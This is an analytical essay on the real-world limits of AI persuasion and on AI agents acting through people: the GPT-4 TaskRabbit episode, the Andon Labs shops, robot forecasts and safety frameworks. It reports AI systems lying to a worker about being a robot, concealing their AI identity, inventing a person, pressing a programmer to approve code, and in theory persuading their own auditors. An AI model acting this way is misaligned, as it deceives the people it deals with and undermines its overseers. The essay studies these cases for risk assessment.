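The missing cases can make AI look either more or less persuasive than it is. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 attempts to get a favour from strangers, and 40 succeed. Of the 960 failures, people report only 5. If victims discover and report 15 of the successes, the public record contains 20 cases, and the success rate appears to be 75% when it is actually 4%. If no victim finds out, the record contains only the 5 failures, and the success rate appears to be zero.

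Collections of incidents also miss cases that nobody reports. The support organisation Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, but only among people who came forward or whose families did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from press articles. One entry, *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates*, covers a Swiss experiment and classes it as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. The monitor can therefore include an experiment that had a press release, but it misses any fraud that no journalist hears about.

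AISI's report is more informative here because it gives both the number of runs in which improper behaviour was found and the number in which none was. But AISI staff discovered the incident only when their security system flagged unusual network traffic, up to three days after the behaviour began. They had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

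## How an AI without a body gets things done through people

An AI without a body can still cause physical events by getting people or machines to act for it. AI agents have already hired shop staff, ordered stock and had people fill the shelves. But in the best-documented trials, people gave the agent its money and handled the legal formalities, and customers and employees often outwitted it.

### Four routes to a physical effect

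On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a digital system would not be powerless. They say an AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. With internet access, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It could also take control of robots, or its developers might put it in charge of them.

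| Route | What the AI needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paying someone | Money, a way to send it, and a way to check the work | The worker does the job badly or refuses a suspicious request |
| Instructing staff | An employer who gives it authority, and a reliable memory | Staff ignore it, or it forgets its own rules |
| Deceiving a helper | A believable identity and story | The helper checks the story, or learns the truth later and stops |
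| Operating machines | Access, and machines that can do the job | A machine breaks down, or someone cuts off the access |

Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of AI bringing groups of people together. In one, language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, a language model accidentally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

The parade shows that text on a screen can have physical effects. But it offered people something they already wanted, and it took only an evening of their time. Getting a parcel collected or a machine repaired is harder for an AI, because a particular person has to do a particular job properly.

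### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known example of an AI getting this kind of help comes from the report OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the testing organisation METR, was checking whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. At one point GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

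The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, since it couldn't solve the puzzle itself. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, because the model couldn't use a browser. People often leave out the researcher's role when they retell this story. The researchers also concluded that this early version of GPT-4 was ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself. The episode is good evidence that a model could invent a plausible lie when a helper became suspicious, but weak evidence that it could have found and hired the helper by itself.

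The worker had asked the right question but had no way to check the answer. The job was also tiny, and people have much more reason to insist on proof when a stranger asks them to carry a package across a border.

### RentAHuman

In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and an agent searches the profiles and assigns a job. The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, so it doesn't need a bank account.

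Within days, the site claimed that 70,000 people had signed up. Only about 70 agents had connected to it, according to Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs*. One ad offered $100 for holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it. Another offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and a third asked someone to collect a package from a post office.

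Gizmodo doubted that agents acting on their own had posted these jobs. Liteplo worked for the company whose use of the site he cited as proof that real businesses were hiring through it. Only 13% of the users had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, which suggests that most had signed up out of curiosity. The one person Gizmodo found who said he had done a job and been paid was the head of a startup, and the job was checking some software files, which doesn't require a body.

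These figures come from the site's first week, so they don't show whether it later found real customers. They do suggest that the site at that point lacked agents with money and a reason to spend it, rather than people willing to consider the work. An agent also doesn't need a special website to find workers, as a shop in San Francisco showed two months later.

### A shopkeeper that gave away its stock

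Andon Labs, the company behind that shop, had begun with a smaller one. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions told it that Andon Labs would restock the shop for an hourly fee, so it didn't have to find or persuade anyone to do the physical work.

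The customers were better at influencing Claudius than it was at managing them. They talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also failed to accept a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

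Claudius had trouble with its helpers as well. It imagined a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real employee said no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius had newer models, better tools and an AI "chief executive" to supervise it. Money-losing weeks became rare. The supervisor cut discounts by about 80% but also tripled refunds, and Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite the supervisor. Making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering customers helped more.

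Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job. It had no authority to employ anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* fooled the system even more thoroughly when they tested it. According to an extract quoted on Hacker News, they used a fake board document to persuade the chief executive that it had lost its powers, and everything in the machine became free.

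Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful, which made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius was friendly and fluent, but it believed people and gave in to them, which is not the social weakness people usually expect of a machine. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded people didn't test for this weakness, because nobody was trying to take anything from the AI. An AI that relies on human helpers has to deal with people who want more money or less work, and some of them will lie to it. However, many of Claudius's customers were trying to trick it for fun, and a developer could train a model to bargain harder.

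### Staff who answer to an AI

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and gifts. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude models, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. Luna hired two of them, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and arranged for a firm to install a security system. It got these physical results by sending messages and using the card.

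According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would make hiring harder. But it admitted being an AI to an applicant who remarked that its camera was off. Felix Johnson asked whether he would ever speak to a human during the interview process, and Luna said no, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). He took a job at the shop, so an AI may not have to deceive people to get them to work for it.

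The employees could also rely on Andon Labs, though, which signed the lease, helped with permits, and formally employed them with guaranteed pay. If power rests largely on authority and trust, Luna got most of both from the company. An AI acting without anyone's permission would have to pay in advance or find people willing to take a risk on a stranger.

Even with this support, Luna was a weak manager. Luna and Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 late arrivals, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Some of the approved absences left the San Francisco shop without staff, forcing it to close. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that one employee there told the *New York Times* she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

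In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* shows how much help it needed:

1. Luna had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, but it lost track of the policy and kept excusing the employee.
2. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the staff handbook.
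3. Luna found the policy and proposed a verbal warning.
4. Andon Labs told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place.
5. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Hiring a replacement also went badly. Andon Labs replayed the decision 21 times across several models, and in every run the model recommended an applicant with several warning signs in their record. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring them. Only an Andon Labs rule requiring at least one reference stopped the appointment.

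Managing from a distance also has limits that a better memory wouldn't remove. When an employee working alone told Luna that they were leaving during a shift, Luna ordered them to come back. The front-door camera showed the shop open and empty. A manager in the shop could have asked what was wrong or minded the till.

Mona's mistakes fit the view that a mind without a body lacks practical sense. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff could correct Mona because they knew what the food was for. An AI that hid its purpose from its helpers would lose much of this advice.

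Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, attributes the loss to Luna's lenience. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would equal nearly all of the loss if Luna's account pays the rent.

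### From one errand to a long project

Running a shop takes more cooperation than collecting a parcel, which needs only one person to agree once. The same people have to come back every day, suppliers have to keep answering, and someone has to notice when things go wrong. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote after 13 days, Luna complains of vendors who stop replying.

Suppose an AI hires a different helper for each of a project's 50 steps, and each helper has a 95% chance of doing the step properly. If a single failure ruins the project, it has an 8% chance of success. If the AI can spot each failure and hire a second person to redo that step, the chance rises to 88%.

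Hiring a second person works only if the AI has money to spare, it can check the work, and failures do no lasting harm. Checking is difficult from a distance, since a photograph can show that a box has arrived but not that its contents work.

Secrecy also gets harder as a project grows. A courier learns little from one parcel, but people who work on something for months see more of it and can talk to each other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might avoid this problem by needing only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. In their scenario, the AI makes up for having few workers with scientific ability far beyond anything the shop trials tested, so those trials can neither support the scenario nor rule it out.

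### How many people an AI would still need

The longest project would be for AI to keep itself running without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when it could do so. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to keep growing in number if every human died.

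Cotra thinks this will probably happen within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Much of their disagreement concerns robots. Factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra, Yudkowsky and Soares think the main problem is the software that controls them, which would improve along with AI in general. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, because a human hand has far better touch and control, and a human body can work for decades and heal from injuries.

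If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million a year within a decade. Cotra would extrapolate this kind of trend once robots were good enough. Lee answers that reliability matters as much as numbers. If each robot needed a factory repair every week, a fleet of a million would need 52 million repairs a year. He also points to a simple delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still hasn't.

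Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip factories would be profitable, and she expects AI to get better at working things out by trial and error. Luna's trouble with its own attendance policy shows that having the information somewhere isn't enough, but we can't infer much about the systems of 2036 from one shop in 2026.

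Cotra and Lee both accept that AI could direct an economy well before it could do without human bodies. Cotra imagines people with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do, working alongside millions of robots. She thinks thousands of people might be enough. Lee expects far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be there.

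Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement. Andon Market's employees do take instructions from an AI, but they have a human employer and can quit. Many other people could support an AI without taking orders from it. For example, an engineer who keeps a power station running may supply a data centre as well as a hospital, and couldn't easily cut off one without the other.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track that number as it falls, because once it reaches the thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to rely on a small group of people who help willingly or under threat.

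## What these limits mean for risk assessment

Suppose an assessor knows that a conversation with an AI moves opinions by 12.9 points. To estimate the risk, she also needs to know how many people the AI can contact, how many of them will engage with it, how long the effect lasts, and what those people would have to do before anyone came to harm.

| What to estimate | What limits it | Evidence so far |
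|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many people the AI can contact | Channel | Very little, because researchers recruit the participants |
| Willingness to engage: the share who stay for the conversation | Channel | Very little, because researchers pay the participants |
| Effect per conversation | Skill | Many controlled experiments |
| Persistence: how much of the effect remains later | Skill, and channel if the AI can talk to the person again | A few follow-up surveys |
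| Action: what has to happen before there is harm | Means of action | Petitions, small donations and a few shops |

The best evidence is about the effect per conversation, which is also the figure used in headlines. In both examples below, the result depends at least as much on numbers that nobody has measured well as it does on that effect.

### Persuading a million people

Suppose a campaign uses an AI to contact a million adults about a policy, and 2% of them complete a conversation. Suppose also that the AI's effect on those people is the same as in the contests with human experts, where it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

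- People who complete a conversation: 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000
- Average shift per person contacted, straight afterwards: 0.02 × 12.9 = 0.258 points
- Average shift per person contacted, months later: 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.038 points

The confidence interval for the lasting effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the final figure could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.066 points. The final figure depends even more on the share of people who finish the conversation, which is set at 2% here. If 0.2% finish, the figure is 0.004 points, and if 20% finish, it is 0.38 points.

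Whether such a small shift does harm depends on the decision it affects. Suppose, generously, that each point on the scale moves the vote by one percentage point. Among the million people, the lasting shift would then move 380 votes and the immediate shift 2,580. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A campaign that held its conversations in the last days before a close vote wouldn't need the effect to last.

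An assessor also has to subtract what would have happened without AI. People would need about 4,700 hours to hold 20,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary human persuaders, that would cost £56,000. A rich campaign can already afford this, although its human persuaders would have a smaller effect than AI. AI makes a bigger difference to a group that can't hire hundreds of people.

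Advertising is another alternative to chatbots. In the minimum-wage experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised support for their side by an average of 13.6 percentage points. The researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study to estimate that a campaign video would have raised it by 5.9 points. But getting someone to watch a short video is much easier than getting them to hold a conversation. If 30% of a group watched the video and 2% completed the chat, the video would raise support across the whole group by 1.8 points and the chatbot by 0.3. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that people's exposure to messages varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message.

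The 2% would be far too low for an assistant that people already use every day. If a million regular users each had one such conversation, the lasting shift would be 1.9 points, 50 times the shift at 2%. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain power because they can decide which positions their models argue for. Equal access to the models wouldn't remove this advantage. But a company that biased its model's answers would run some risk of being caught, because any outsider can ask the model about both sides of an issue and compare the replies.

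### When one person is enough

A thief may need only one employee, at any of several hundred companies, to reveal a password. Assume that an AI approaches 200 employees at different companies and that each has a 1% chance of complying. If the attempts are independent, so that one person's response doesn't affect the next person's, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

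If an AI is trying to get a password, how long its persuasion lasts hardly matters. The average effect on opinions isn't much help in estimating the risk either, because an AI that tried to persuade 200 people would succeed even if only one of them gave it the password.

The 1% figure is a guess, because the persuasion experiments asked for much smaller and safer favours. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The table shows how the answer changes under other invented assumptions.

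| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% per attempt, all independent | 87% |
| 0.01% per attempt, all independent | 2% |
| 1% per attempt, but each refusal has a 2% chance of ending the whole campaign | 33% |
| The same, but each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 9% |
| A 50% chance that a shared filter blocks every message, and otherwise 2% per attempt | 49% |
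| 1% for the first 100 attempts, then 2% because the AI learns from its failures | 95% |

The AI's attempts are not independent, because one suspicious employee can trigger warnings or detection that protect everyone the AI has not yet approached. But if the AI sends all 200 messages within a minute, it gets its answers before any warning can spread. A quick response might still stop it from using what it obtains.

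Shared defences also link the outcomes of the attempts. If all 200 companies buy the same email filter, it will probably stop either nearly all of the messages or hardly any. In the table, this lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 49%, although the average chance per attempt is still 1%. But if the filter fails, many employees might comply at once, which would make a disaster more likely.

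### Frictions outside the conversation

Some obstacles remain however well the AI talks. Here is what each one limits, and how far better technology would weaken it.

| Friction | What it limits | Would better models or voices erode it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Channel and action | Yes, if the check relies on a face or voice. Much less if it relies on a physical key or a known phone number |
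| Limited attention | Channel | Only partly, because people have no more hours in the day |
| Existing relationships | Skill and channel | Partly, through impersonation or a long relationship with the AI itself |
| Second approvers | Action | Little if the second person checks independently. More if the AI can talk to both |
| In-person requirements | Channel and action | Hardly, but hired helpers or capable robots could |

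Identity checks can keep an AI from opening an account or approving a payment. Hackenburg and colleagues expect online services to verify their users more strictly as AI improves. Checks that depend on recognising someone are getting weaker, as the fake video call at Arup showed. Calling a colleague back on a number from the company directory is a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the original caller was. But strong identity checks don't make social skill irrelevant, because a persuasive AI could still talk the owner of a security key into using it on the AI's behalf.

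Limited attention is probably the biggest limit on mass persuasion. Few people will spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with an unknown account, and those who do may already care about the subject. A more entertaining model would keep some of them talking longer. But if every campaign used one, people would receive many more messages and might answer fewer of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. An AI with a cloned voice can exploit someone else's relationship with the target for a few minutes, while a companion chatbot can build its own over months. Relationships also protect people, because someone who gets a strange request can ask a friend about it. An AI can remove that protection by persuading the person to keep the request secret, but not just by having a better voice.

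**Second approvers** can greatly reduce the risk if they judge each request for themselves. If each of the 200 companies required two people to agree, and the second person also had a 1% chance of being fooled, independently of the first, the chance per company would be 0.01%. The chance that at least one company is fooled would fall from 87% to 2%. If the second person instead approved half of the fraudulent requests that the first had approved, the chance per company would be 0.5%, and the chance that at least one is fooled would still be 63%.

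In-person requirements, such as showing a passport at a bank counter, block an AI that has no body, however natural its voice sounds. It would have to send someone, and the bank would have a record of the visit. But these requirements also burden honest customers, who have to make the same trip.

Organisations might also remove these frictions to save money, without any AI persuading them to. A company that replaces its second approver with another AI loses a human check, and the shopkeeping trials showed how easily a forged document can fool an AI supervisor. If both approvers run on the same model, a message that fools one will probably fool the other.

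### Safeguards that developers control

A developer can train a model to refuse to manipulate people, but models have refused inconsistently. Chen and colleagues found in their August 2025 experiment that the chatbots agreed to every political persuasion task. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes tests from the same month in which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade people of controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time. They tried less often when the topic was unambiguously harmful. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

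These tests measure whether a model will attempt persuasion, but they don't measure how well the attempt would work. Developers also have good reasons not to make models refuse all persuasion. For example, a health service may want help encouraging people to get vaccinated. A single request for a persuasive message looks much the same whether the message will be used once or a million times, so monitoring an account's overall activity is a better way to spot a mass campaign.

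A company could also slow its model down. In the text contests, limits on speed and length cut the AI's effect by about 4 points. But a company would have little reason to make its product slower, and a fraudster running his own copy of a model could remove the limit, along with any refusals and monitoring.

### What Google DeepMind measures

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has a specific threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if two conditions hold:

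1. It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of its conversations.
2. This could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Under the framework, a model that reaches the threshold should be secure against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company argues against more burdensome measures because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning applies better to a propaganda campaign than to a fraudulent payment, which takes only minutes.

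Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for the threshold. The company recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read cards with common arguments. The researchers compared changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

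Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that talking with the model raised the odds of a change in belief by a factor of up to 3.6 compared with reading cards, the non-AI alternative. If 10 out of 100 people changed their view after reading the cards, up to about 29 would do so after talking with the model. The result was below the company's alert threshold, a lower limit meant to give early warning. The model card doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. Google DeepMind has since published model cards for newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

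Akbulut and colleagues extended this work to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, divided money between invented investment funds, or chose between invented food supplements. The AI did best on investments and worst on supplements. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less effective than the cards used for comparison at strengthening people's existing preferences about supplements. The cards may have been unusually convincing there, because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Results in India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. An assessor therefore can't assume that a low score on one subject or in one country applies to another.

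The researchers also counted eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about policy. They appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, the results suggest that a filter that counts manipulative phrases would poorly predict how many people change their minds.

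The study measured effects straight after one-to-one text conversations, so it provides little evidence about how long the effects last, how many people an AI could reach, or how voice would change the results. It couldn't ethically expose anyone to serious harm, which is the outcome the threshold covers. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the results don't necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

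The threshold also covers only misuse by people. The framework deals separately with models that might undermine human control, and the Gemini 3 Pro tests for that risk cover stealth and the model's awareness of its own situation. One of them checks whether a model can break the rules of a customer-support job without getting caught. The threshold and these tests could both miss an AI that presses a programmer to approve its code, as an agent did in AISI's tests.

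### OpenAI, the EU and the international report

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked it alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. The new version limited the tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

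Most fraud falls far short of that definition, since it would take 8,000 thefts the size of the one at Arup to do $200 billion of damage. It would also be hard for mass persuasion to meet the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible. But the approach leaves a gap because investigations find misuse after it has begun, while a tracked category requires a company to test a model before releasing it. Rules for a company's own customers also don't measure how persuasive the model is, which matters if someone steals it or if the model itself manipulates people.

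The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers. But the code is voluntary, and developers define their own levels of acceptable risk, so two companies could test similar models and reach different conclusions. Like Google DeepMind, xAI tests for harmful manipulation, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

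The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews research for governments and sets no threshold. It concludes that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that manipulation with AI has occurred in the real world but isn't yet widespread. The report came out in February, four months before Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI could beat expert persuaders. An assessor who relied on it would probably underestimate how persuasive AI can be in a single conversation, but its conclusion that manipulation isn't yet widespread still fits the evidence on reach.

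| Source | What it covers or measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Changes in belief and behaviour after a conversation, compared with reading cards | Reach, persistence, voice, and manipulation that no person ordered |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Misuse, through investigations and usage rules | A persuasion threshold that a model must stay below before release |
| EU code of practice | Risks to large populations and to important decision-makers | A common test or numerical limit |
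| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Published evidence up to its release | Any rule about what developers must do |

### Catastrophic risk or ordinary harm?

The case for treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk is strongest where a few people control something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI with goals of its own could try to influence the people who audit it. If it convinced one of them to dismiss a warning, what it did next could do far more damage than persuasion does directly. Estimating the risk by multiplying the effect per conversation by the number of people persuaded would miss this danger.

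Concentrated power adds another risk. Whoever controls a single model can give every conversation the same slant without recruiting anyone. Millions of human canvassers would disagree with one another, and some would refuse to spread a lie. A government that had this control during a disputed election might be able to make the effects of a temporary change of opinion permanent by changing the rules before opinion shifted back.

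On the other hand, the measured effects are modest and mostly fade. People already face skilled advertisers, politicians and swindlers, and courts, journalists and rival campaigns help them resist. If both sides of a dispute use AI, some of the effect should cancel out. Treating every persuasive model as a potential catastrophe would also hold back useful ones. But lesser harms can still be very serious for the people affected, and they need safeguards too. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers could keep a retired teacher from losing her savings to a chatbot scam.

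For campaigns run by outsiders, the evidence favours the ordinary view, because outsiders have to find willing listeners and most of their effects disappear within months. The catastrophic view is more convincing for a company or government that controls a widely used assistant, and for an AI that can talk to its own overseers. In those cases the AI already has a way to reach people, and the people it reaches may have the power to act for it.

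Persuasion experiments about the minimum wage can't show how dangerous an AI would be to its overseers. A more relevant test would give trained reviewers a set of AI-written software changes, some of them harmful, and pay them for correct decisions. Half the reviewers would work alone, and the other half would discuss each change with an AI trying to get it approved. The difference in how many harmful changes the two groups approved would measure persuasion where it could do the most damage. Many workplaces require a second, independent reviewer, and repeating the test with one would show how much of that danger the requirement removes.
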